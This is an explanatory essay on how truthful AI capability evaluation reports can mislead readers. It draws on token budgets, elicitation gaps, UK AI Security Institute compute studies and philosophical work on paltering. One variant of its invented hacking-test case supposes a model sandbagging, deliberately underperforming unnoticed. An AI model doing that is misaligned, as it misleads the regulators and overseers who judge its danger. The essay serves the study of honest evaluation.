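# When an Honest AI Evaluation Report Misleads About What a System Can Do

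## What an evaluation report says and who relies on it

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. For example, a tester might set a model a series of computer network break-ins and count the successes. Measuring what the model tends to do, such as how often it would attempt a break-in unprompted, requires a different kind of test. AI companies, government institutes and independent laboratories all run capability evaluations and report the results to people who mostly could not run the tests themselves. Those readers then decide whether to buy a product, invest in a company or restrict a model.

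An evaluation report can mislead readers even when every figure in it is accurate. Most often, the tests draw out less than the model can do, and readers take the low score to mean that the model is weak. Testers can also get an accurate score under favourable conditions, which can lead customers to expect more than the product delivers.

### Running an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks, which researchers call a benchmark when many testers share it. Hacking is usually tested with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the tester hides a secret string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system and the model has to retrieve it. Other benchmarks consist of software faults to repair, mathematics problems or medical conversations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on seven benchmarks of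 these kinds and describes the mechanics of evaluation in unusual detail. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple ReAct scaffold, in which the model writes down its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. The model had a command line and Python for programming and mathematics, but no tools for medical and general-knowledge questions. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary.

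Every run needs a limit, usually a token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write while working on a task. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Because the model rereads its earlier steps each time it acts, a long task uses many more tokens than the length of the final answer would suggest. By their count, testers typically allow about 16,000 tokens for a conversation in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and about 1 million for a problem in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million for each.

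The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets, and an attempt can mean a whole run or a single answer within it. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five independent runs at every task and let it submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the experiment, the software told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other it only acknowledged receipt. Two testers could therefore report success rates for the same model on the same tasks and mean different things by them.

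Scoring is automatic where the task allows. A hacking task counts as solved if the model produces the flag, and a programming task counts as solved if the model's code passes the tests supplied with it. A second language model usually grades free-text answers. In HealthBench, it grades them against criteria that physicians wrote. Reports most often give the result as a pass rate, the fraction of attempts that succeeded.

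Choosing prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts is part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds other techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or having copies of the model criticise one another. Testers can also train the model further. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often fail to carry over from one model or task to the next. Even a tester who has tried hard therefore cannot be sure of having found the model's best performance.

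Testers don't always try to measure a model's full ability. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on one of its own sets of hacking tasks, and acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Keeping the conditions fixed also lets it compare one model with another. A low cap can be a reasonable choice, provided that readers know about it.

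### Where the results appear

Developers describe their tests and results mainly in the system card, a report they publish with a model. Some companies call it a model card or model report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for such reports, starting with tests of chemical and biological capabilities that someone could misuse. They found that companies cite these results to support important claims about risk, but with little consistency in how much they disclose about the tests. They also noted that several in-house teams and outside evaluators often contribute to one report, under intense time pressure and on a schedule set by the product launch.

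Companies copy scores from system cards or launch announcements into sales material. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview*, a catalogue page for a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, lists scores of 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 76.3% on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The BrowseComp score has a brief note beside it, "with context management", but the programming score has none. The page also repeats, word for word, a sentence from MiniMax's launch page about how fast the model finished the programming benchmark, so a buyer who reads that claim on both pages has still found only one source.

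Investor filings can be even vaguer. In the summary of its Hong Kong listing document, MiniMax says its video model reached the market "with competitive results on global benchmarks". The passage gives no score and names no benchmark. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for its US share offering in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, highlighted one of the filing's few concrete product figures: Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that neither the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so investors cannot assume that an official has checked such a figure just because it appears in the filing.

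Results also reach governments. McCaslin and colleagues note that testing for dangerous capabilities is a key part of the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. AISI tests some models itself before release, so the British government does not have to rely wholly on the developer's account.

### Score, capability and conclusion

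Readers of all these documents tend to treat three claims as one. The first is the score, which is the share of tasks the model solved under stated conditions. The second is about the model's capability, meaning what it can or cannot do. The third is a conclusion about risk or fitness for a purpose, such as that the model is safe to release or can take over a company's bookkeeping. A tester can establish the score from the record, but the other two claims need further evidence even when the score is correct.

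AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats capability as a curve that shows how performance changes as a model gets more compute. A score at a single compute budget is one point on that curve. If performance was still rising when the test stopped, the score is only a lower bound on capability. McFadyen and colleagues compare a test with a tight budget and a single submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

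A capable model may fail for reasons other than lack of budget. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examines the full records of almost 6,400 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, an average of ten attempts per model and task. One model refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, writing that the problem could not be solved with the information provided. Two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one in every turn. A pass rate may not distinguish failures caused by these behaviors, or by faults in the test software, from failures caused by inability.

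A success is easier to interpret than a failure, because a model that fairly solved a task must have been able to solve it. But the success is evidence only of what the model can do under the test's conditions. If a model solved the task on its fortieth submission, after feedback that each earlier answer was wrong, the test has not shown that it would succeed on the first try when a customer uses it.

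To draw a conclusion about risk from a model's capabilities, a report needs to explain how harm would come about. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state who would misuse the model, what route they would take and which of the model's abilities they would depend on. They also ask for the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. Their example is a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is probably much easier than giving real help in a laboratory, a model that scores below 60% has very likely not reached expert level. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that it has, so more testing is needed. The inference from a low score depends on the test being easy and on the tester having properly drawn out the model's abilities. A poor score on a hard test with a small budget is much weaker evidence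 that the model lacks the capability.

Conclusions about usefulness also depend on assumptions. Someone might read that a model repairs 80% of the faults in a public benchmark and infer that it will repair 80% of those in a bank's payment system. That reader is assuming that the two sets of faults are alike and that the bank will run the model as the testers did.

### What buyers, investors and regulators need

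Buyers want to know what a product will do for them at a price they can afford. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision-makers in which productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%) were the leading measures by which companies judge their AI projects. Futurum sells advice in this market, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the order of priorities is plausible. A benchmark score doesn't directly measure productivity or savings. To use one, a buyer has to know whether the product comes with the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts as the test, and what each run cost.

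Investors read scores as evidence about competition. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive advantage at 9.0, and began its reasoning with a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. But its analysts said the real advantage lay in the revenue of Anthropic's coding product and its hold on customers. To rely on a comparison like this one, an investor needs to know that both models were tested under matching conditions. Investors also have to consider danger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

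Regulators who deal with dangerous capabilities need an estimate of how much a skilled and well-funded person could get out of the model. Performance on a small budget matters to them too because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, it indicates what people with few resources could do. McCaslin and colleagues describe the regulator's problem as avoiding both too much and too little caution.

Understated and overstated scores therefore harm different people. An understated score mainly hurts those who judge danger, since they may approve a model they would otherwise have held back. It does less harm to buyers, who may pass over a good product or get a better one than they expected. Those who judge usefulness are hurt mainly by overstated scores, because they pay for performance they don't get. There are exceptions to this division. Overstated danger can lead to unnecessary restrictions,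 a company that lets a model act freely on its own network is judging danger as well as usefulness, and investors can lose money from either error.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, but AISI has compared its two token budgets, 2.5 million and 50 million, in its own hacking tests.

A developer gives a new model 100 hacking tasks. The model gets one attempt at each, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and solves 12. The developer reports all of this correctly and concludes that the model "lacks advanced cyber capability". That conclusion goes beyond the score to make a claim about capability, and a reader deciding whether the model needs restrictions will probably draw a conclusion about risk from it.

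The case has five variants. In each, the model scores 12 out of 100 and the developer reports that score correctly. The variants differ in the evidence behind the conclusion, what the developer knew, or where a reader could find the cap.

- Variant A: nobody ever ran another test. Neither the developer nor anyone else knows how the model would do with a larger budget.
- Variant B: the developer also ran an internal trial, on 20 tasks chosen at random from the 100, with 50 million tokens per attempt. The model solved 9 of them, or 45%. Twenty tasks make a small sample, and a standard 95% margin of error around that figure runs from roughly 26% to 66%. The developer left the trial out of the report.
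- Variant C: the developer discloses the cap, but only in an appendix. The main text gives the 12 out of 100 and the conclusion.
- Variant D: the full report is complete and states the cap openly. The developer also sends customers a summary, which repeats the score and the conclusion and drops the cap.
- Variant E: the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody knew, including the people who ran the test and wrote the report.

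## How a true statement can mislead

The developer in the invented case reports the score correctly in all five variants. To judge the report, it helps to separate four properties that people often run together:

- A report is accurate if its sentences are true.
- It is honest if its authors believe those sentences and do not aim to deceive anyone.
- It is misleading if a reasonable reader comes away with a false belief.
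- It is deceptive if its authors intended that effect.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser make similar distinctions in *Paltering* (2009). They define a full lie as one in which the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false and the listener ends up with a false belief. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a writer who tries to deceive employers with an inflated letter of recommendation may fail, because employers discount the praise in such letters.

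The first example is a report that states only that the model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks. Variant B appears twice below because the developer might have left out the 45% result on purpose or by mistake.

| Variant | Accurate | Honest | Misleading | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody tried a larger budget | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model can do much better | No |
| B: the developer hid the 45% result | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
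| B: the developer overlooked the 45% result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E: the model underperformed on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In Variant E, any deception lies in the model's behavior, since the authors believed the score and meant no harm by it.

The developer's actual report also concluded that the model "lacks advanced cyber capability", which may be false. If the developer in Variant B regards 45% as advanced, that sentence is a lie. In Variant A, the developer had no evidence either way, so the sentence, if false, is what the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls a negligent falsehood, a false claim by someone who took too little care to check it (*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, 2021).

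### Why readers take the score for a limit

Even without that conclusion, many readers would infer that the model can't do much better than 12 out of 100. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people draw inferences of this kind. According to Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, people who talk to each other normally expect cooperation, which he broke down into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and perhaps no more.
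- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that a speaker is following these maxims and infer whatever must be true if the speaker is. Grice called what the speaker conveys this way an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is, or at least may be, open, since otherwise the reply would be irrelevant. If the passer-by knows the garage is closed, the reply misleads the driver even though it is true.

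Grice also set out a general pattern for working out an implicature. Applied to the hacking score, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer has written that the model solved 12 of 100 tasks.
2. The developer published the report to inform people about what the model can do, and has given no sign of holding anything back.
3. Those people want to know how much the model could achieve at its best. If the developer knew of a much higher result, the maxim of Quantity would require mentioning it.
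4. The developer mentions none, and so presumably knows of none.
5. The developer has the model, the tasks and the expertise. If a much higher score were within reach, the developer would probably have found it.
6. So 12 out of 100 is about the model's limit.

In Variant B, the reader goes wrong at step 4, because the developer does know of a higher result. In Variant A, step 4 is correct and the mistake comes at step 5, because nobody looked for one. In another of Grice's examples, a traveler asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveler concludes only that the speaker doesn't know which town. By the same logic, the reader of Variant A should conclude only that the developer knows of no higher result. Readers go further because they expect a tester to have looked for one.

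Sometimes readers can see that information is missing. Grice imagines a tutor who recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising his English and his attendance. The employer notices that the letter has nothing about philosophy and infers that the student is bad at it. But Variant B gives its reader no sign that a second trial took place. Grice warned that a speaker who violates a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" is liable to mislead.

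A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. In Variant A, the developer could write, "We capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and did not test larger budgets, so the model may be able to solve many more." Readers could then no longer treat the lack of a higher score as evidence of a limit on the model's ability. Stating the cap alone would be enough for a specialist, but not for someone who doesn't know whether 2.5 million tokens is a lot.

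The same addition would not repair Variant B. Part of it would be false, because the developer did test a larger budget. The remark that the model "may" solve more would be true, but readers would infer that the developer didn't know whether it would. To cancel the implicature, the developer has to give the result: "With 50 million tokens per attempt, the model solved 9 of 20 tasks." If secrecy prevents that, the developer can openly decline to cooperate, which Grice called opting out, by saying that it has other results and will not publish them.

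### Whether misleading is better than lying

Suppose the developer in Variant B hid the trial but took care to write nothing false. An old moral tradition counts that care in the developer's favor. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, places Kant in this tradition, along with Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop. When pursuers who didn't recognize the bishop asked him whether he had seen Athanasius, he truthfully answered that Athanasius was near.

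Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that deliberately misleading someone with a true statement is as bad as lying to them, if everything else is equal. In Barber's reconstruction of her argument, a moral difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome and motive are the same in both cases, and the choice of method, a false sentence or a misleading true one, matters no more than an attacker's choice between a knife and a gun. Saul makes an exception for testimony under oath, where she thinks lying can be worse.

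Barber agrees with Saul about lying, but points out that method sometimes matters. Borrowing a neighbor's bicycle with permission differs from taking it at night, even if the motive and the outcome are the same. He also notes that in 1997 Jonathan Adler considered and rejected an argument like hers.

Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that lying and misleading damage a speaker's credibility differently. In his example, Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British home secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times in a television interview, and Howard evaded it every time. Viewers learned not to trust what Howard implied, but they had no new reason to doubt what he plainly stated. People who catch a speaker lying can trust neither. When a speaker only misleads, people can still get the truth by asking directly, and Webber borrows a catch-all question from Adler, "to the best of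 your knowledge, are there other relevant facts?"

This argument works for a regulator who can ask the developer that question and insist on an answer. It is less persuasive for buyers and investors, who have only the report. No report can list every test that nobody ran, so these readers have to rely on what the developer implies as well as what it states. If they can't trust what it implies, the developer is not much more useful to them than one who lies.

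Other philosophers disagree about whether lying is worse than misleading. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, argues that language depends on a shared convention of truthfulness, and that a liar acts unfairly by breaking it, while a misleader does not. Viebahn replied that some lies involve no unfairness of this kind and that fairness is not the only moral difference between the two. Rees, in *Better Lie!*, argues that misleading is worse because it is a greater abuse of trust. A liar needs the listener only to accept what is said, but a misleader also exploits the listener's willingness to work out what is meant. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, sees no good reason to draw the distinction.

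Even the view that lying is worse than misleading does little to excuse the developer who hid the trial. Webber holds that lying is worse only when everything else is equal, and he accepts that a serious case of misleading can be worse than a trivial lie. The developer's case is serious because it creates a false belief about whether a model can break into computer networks.

### Experiments on paltering

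Schauer and Zeckhauser used the old word "paltering" for deceiving people by means other than a literal falsehood. They suspected that it does more total harm than lying because it is harder to detect and punish, but they had no data on this. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) later defined it more narrowly, as the active use of true statements to create a false impression, and reported experiments on how well it works and how people judge it.

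In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land. Research assistants, posing as fellow participants, played the buyers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and every buyer secretly planned to develop it commercially. When the seller asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied or paltered, depending on the group. Buyers who paltered began their answer with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

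| Buyer's answer | Sellers who grasped the real plan | Average lowest price the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the palter and the lie were small enough that they could have been due to chance. When the sellers then learned the buyers' real plans, they rated the honesty of truthful buyers at 6.0 out of 7, palterers at 3.0 and liars at 2.3. The difference between palterers and liars was again not statistically significant.

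People are nevertheless more comfortable with paltering than with lying. In another experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. The buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group chose between the truth and a lie, and 55% lied. The other group chose between the truth and a palter about how well the car had started in the cold the week before, and 71% paltered, even though the experimenters had set the chance of a sale at 80% after a lie and only 60% after a palter.

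The two sides also judge the same palter differently. In an experiment with 258 people, those who imagined being the seller rated its ethics at 3.4 out of 7, and those who imagined being the buyer rated it at 2.5. In an online negotiation, experimenters told 51 buyers to answer honestly, and 10 of them paltered anyway. Rogers and colleagues suggest that some people may regard paltering as close to honesty. The developer in Variant B might sincerely regard the report as close to honest too.

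Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, appears to be harder to excuse when it answers a direct question. Among 255 people who imagined selling a car, those who paltered in reply to a direct question rated their own ethics at 2.7, compared with 3.4 for those who paltered without being asked. This is a reason for regulators to ask explicitly about other trials.

The researchers also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said they lied. This survey deserves less weight than the experiments. Scientists have questioned data in several other papers by a co-author, Francesca Gino. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a public record of who collected the data, three of her four co-authors state that she was involved in the executive survey but not in the six experiments. The fourth, Zeckhauser, answered that he didn't know.

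All of these experiments concern bargaining, and the researchers wrote the palters and later revealed the truth themselves. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often evaluation reports mislead people or how often readers find out. Readers of a report have more time than the sellers had, but they usually can't question the author.

### Whether the reader is to blame

A developer might reply that the readers misled themselves, because the developer never wrote that 12 was the limit and anyone who knows the field knows that scores depend on the budget. Leth describes the common view behind this reply, that speakers are responsible only for what they explicitly say and hearers are responsible for whatever else they take from it.

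Webber rejects that view for two reasons. First, readers don't choose to assume that an author is cooperating, because communication requires it. Second, even if a victim is partly responsible for a harm, what the person who caused it did is not necessarily less bad. US law doesn't leave the matter entirely to readers either. A half-truth can count as a misstatement, and the Federal Trade Commission judges advertising by its "net impression".

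The objection is stronger when readers have reason to be on guard and when they could have found out the truth. Buyers expect exaggeration from sellers, and Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that calling a used car a "cream puff" deceives anyone. But a low score on a hacking test doesn't look like a boast, even when it helps a developer to get a model approved, so readers have less reason to be suspicious. In Variant C, where the cap is in an appendix, a regulator's technical staff have little excuse for missing it, though a customer might. Even a careful reader of Variant B could not have found out about the missing trial.

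### Known readers and detached summaries

An implicature depends on background knowledge that writer and reader share. Specialists who know that hacking scores rise with the token budget may read "12 of 100 at 2.5 million tokens" as a minimum. If the developer sends the same statement to customers, many will read it as a maximum.

Saul's account of negligent misleading covers this situation. She imagines Fred, a public health official who knows about a shortage of COVID-19 tests. He announces, truthfully, that confirmed cases are falling, without considering that people who don't know about the shortage will think the disease is receding. A small token budget can lower a score much as a shortage of tests lowers a case count. A developer who knows that laypeople will read the report can predict their mistake, and is at least negligent if it does nothing to prevent it. That knowledge doesn't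 prove that the developer intended to deceive, but it makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

In another version of Saul's example, Fred explains the shortage carefully, but someone cuts out the explanation and the edited interview goes viral. Saul calls this third-party misuse. The same thing happens to a developer when a journalist quotes its score without the cap. In Variant D, the developer can't blame a third party, because it wrote the summary that dropped the cap. The complete report doesn't help customers who received only the summary.

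Saul concludes that statisticians are responsible for more than the truth of their claims, and sometimes have to step in when others misuse them. Saul's real example is Walter Mebane, an expert on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers. In 2006 he wrote that the law was worth taking seriously as a test for election fraud. After the 2020 US election, conspiracy theorists applied it to the first digits of precinct vote counts, where it doesn't work. Mebane published a correction within days of the vote. By Saul's standard, a developer that finds its score circulating without the cap should publish a correction too.

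## How testing effort changes the score

In Variant B of the invented case, the model solved 12% of the hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 45% of a sample of them with 50 million. The difference of 33 percentage points is an elicitation gap. In 2026, AISI published several measurements of such gaps in real tests.

### Defining the gap

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats an AI agent's score as a function of expenditure, which can mean money, time or tokens. The same idea works for everything else a tester can vary. Let S(m, T, e) be the average score of model m on task set T under setup e, where a setup is one particular combination of prompts, tools, budget, attempts and so on. Let L be a list of setups, and let r be the setup behind the published score. Then:

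gap = (highest S(m, T, e) for any setup e in L) − S(m, T, r)

If L includes r, the gap can't be negative. Adding setups to L can widen the gap but never narrow it. A model therefore has no single elicitation gap, because the size depends on which setups are on the list, and that depends on whose resources count. A customer who uses a product as sold may have only one setup available. A criminal with a few thousand dollars can add larger budgets and publicly available scaffolds. A well-funded group with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also retrain it. For the same published score of 12%, the gap could be zero for the customer and more than 33 points for the group.

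The list has to leave out setups that supply the answer, such as a prompt that contains the flag, because the score would then measure the tester's knowledge. A tester who tries fifty setups once each and reports the best should run that setup again on fresh tasks, because its score was probably partly luck. AISI's elicitation protocol guards against a related error, data leakage, in which material from the test is used to improve the setup.

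### Why a failure proves less than a success

A tester needs only one working setup to show that a model can do a task, but would have to rule out every setup on the list to show that it can't. A failure is evidence against only the setup that produced it, and that evidence is weak because results vary from run to run. A model that solves a task in 45% of runs has about a 5% chance of failing five runs in a row.

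Successes also need checking, because a model may have guessed the answer or seen it during training. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, which rules out a single lucky success. They also warn that newer models may have been trained on some of the FrontierMath problems they used.

If better prompts, more tools and twenty times the budget all leave the score at 12%, an untried setup becomes less likely to raise it to 45%. How much less likely depends on how different the failed setups were from each other and how skillfully they were designed.

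### Where the gap comes from

Prompts take the least effort to change. AISI's protocol suggests wording that encourages a model to think strategically or to break a task into parts. Tools can make a larger difference, since a model with a command line can run its code and read the error message instead of having to predict what the code would do. Tools also affect how useful a large compute budget is, because AISI found that extra compute helps most where the model can check its own work. A tester who varies one thing at a time may therefore miss a gain that appears only when two things change together.

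The scaffold determines whether a model can use a large budget. Some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested can take in only 200,000 tokens at once. The researchers' scaffold began summarizing earlier steps when the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens. Without the summaries, the run would have had to stop when the record reached the model's limit, even with budget left.

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before each reply. McFadyen and colleagues chose high settings and allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per reply, the amount at which accuracy reportedly peaks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. They cite earlier work in which longer runs lowered performance, so more reasoning isn't always better.

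More attempts per task can raise a model's score a lot or not at all. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. With ten independent attempts at each, it would solve about 72 of them at least once, because 1 − 0.88¹⁰ is 0.72. If a model instead always solves the same 12 tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts would leave its score at 12. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these two models, because both would score about 12.

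Real models fall somewhere in between. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer in a run, the share of tasks solved rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depended on feedback. Further submissions added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and 9 when it did not.

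Gains like these belong in the gap only if the user would also find out which answers are right. A hacker knows at once whether a stolen password works, but a patient who gets ten different answers to a medical question has no such check. If nobody can pick out the good answer, a score that counts the best of ten overstates what the patient receives.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. This may give it a skill the original lacked, so a fine-tuned score is relevant only to people who could do the same training. Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a skill the model already has, for example because there are too few examples or because the model learns to imitate a human method that suits it badly. A 2023 estimate, which AISI's protocol repeats, put the benefit of improvements made after training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training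 compute. It described the models of that time and is now mainly of historical interest.

Refusals and safety filters, which both appeared in the hacking attempts AISI examined, lower a score without showing that the model lacks ability. The low score is realistic for ordinary customers, who will run into the same refusals. Someone who has found a way around them will get more out of the model. To estimate how much more, a tester can ask the developer for a version without refusal training.

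Faults and limits in the test software can be harder to notice. If the software ends every run after a set number of turns or minutes, the score stops rising at that point, which looks like a limit on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single reply took longer than 90 minutes, so that their own time limit would not have this effect.

### The AI Security Institute's compute studies

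AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes joint work with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities. Each organization gave models much larger budgets than usual on its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Extra budget had rarely changed results for earlier models, because they tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

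AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million takes a little over four doublings. If the model in the invented case followed this pattern, each doubling would add nearly 8 points, and gaining the next 8 would require a budget of 100 million tokens.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues trace this smooth rise to individual tasks. The number of tokens a model needs to succeed at any one task falls within a fairly narrow range. As the token cap rises, it reaches the range for more and more tasks, so the total score climbs steadily, even though a small increase in the cap takes the model from nearly always failing a given task to mostly succeeding at it.

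In a broader study, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside hacking, with five runs per task without feedback and five with it. They added AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The hacking tests also had five runs per task, but always with feedback. The study includes twelve models in total, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

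For the five other benchmarks, the table gives the six models' average gain in score when the token budget rises from a typical published level to a much larger one. The size of that increase varies greatly between benchmarks, so the last column gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
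|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench appears to gain little, but only because its typical budget was already close to the larger one. AISI's later post on the same research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, measured from 1 million tokens instead of the typical budget. Both results can be correct, because the gain depends on the starting score as well as the best score.

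The FrontierMath average is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems and the spread around it is nearly as large as the average.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. They called a curve flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. The standard is easy to pass, because each model had 355 runs at the capture-the-flag tasks and two successes during the last doubling were enough to count as improvement. The result for any one model therefore means little, although it is more persuasive that all ten had these late successes.

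HealthBench is the clear exception. Every model's score levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. A budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing, but the models used little of it. The software ended a run when a second model judged that three answers in a row had the same meaning, and nearly every run ended that way. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the curve may be flat because the models lacked the medical knowledge, the automatic grader couldn't recognize better answers, or the scaffold suited the task badly.

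When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget on HealthBench among ten shorter runs instead of one long one, the share of conversations with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. A flat curve for one long run therefore doesn't show that a model has reached its limit, though it does give a tester little reason to make such runs longer.

These studies have other limits. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and no fine-tuning, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They tested at most 100 tasks per benchmark, so their scores can't be compared directly with published ones. In its March post, AISI says that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It also mentions results from METR suggesting that some software tasks may not show the same steady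 gains. All the models come from two companies, and both have since released newer ones. The studies are good evidence that testing with a small budget can greatly understate a model's ability, especially in hacking, but they don't show how much a particular budget understates the ability of a model that nobody has tested at a higher one.

### Why a fixed cap fails the longest tasks first

Testers often sum up a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR normally uses a 50% chance of success, while AISI's figures below use 80%, so the two can't be compared directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background on the project. Someone who already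 knew the project might be much faster.

For 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared how long a person takes with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. A model needs thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour, and billions for a week's work. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a model can easily finish the one-minute tasks but will run out partway through many that take several hours. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

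The cap therefore cuts off mostly the longest tasks, which determine the time horizon. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the horizon for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's figures imply that if tokens had been the only obstacle, this twentyfold increase in budget should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold. It rose sevenfold, so the models probably had other limits too.

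These round numbers make the link between human time and tokens look tighter than it is. AISI notes that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and that it has checked the trend only on software and hacking tasks. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no model solved, since nobody knows how many tokens they would need.

A fixed cap can also hide progress between models. If an older model fails at ten-hour tasks whatever its budget, and a newer one solves them with 40 million tokens, both will fail under a cap of 2.5 million and the newer model will look no better. AISI found signs of this in its own results, where the trend in time horizons for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a time horizon that appears to double every eight months under the small cap would double every five months under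 the large one.

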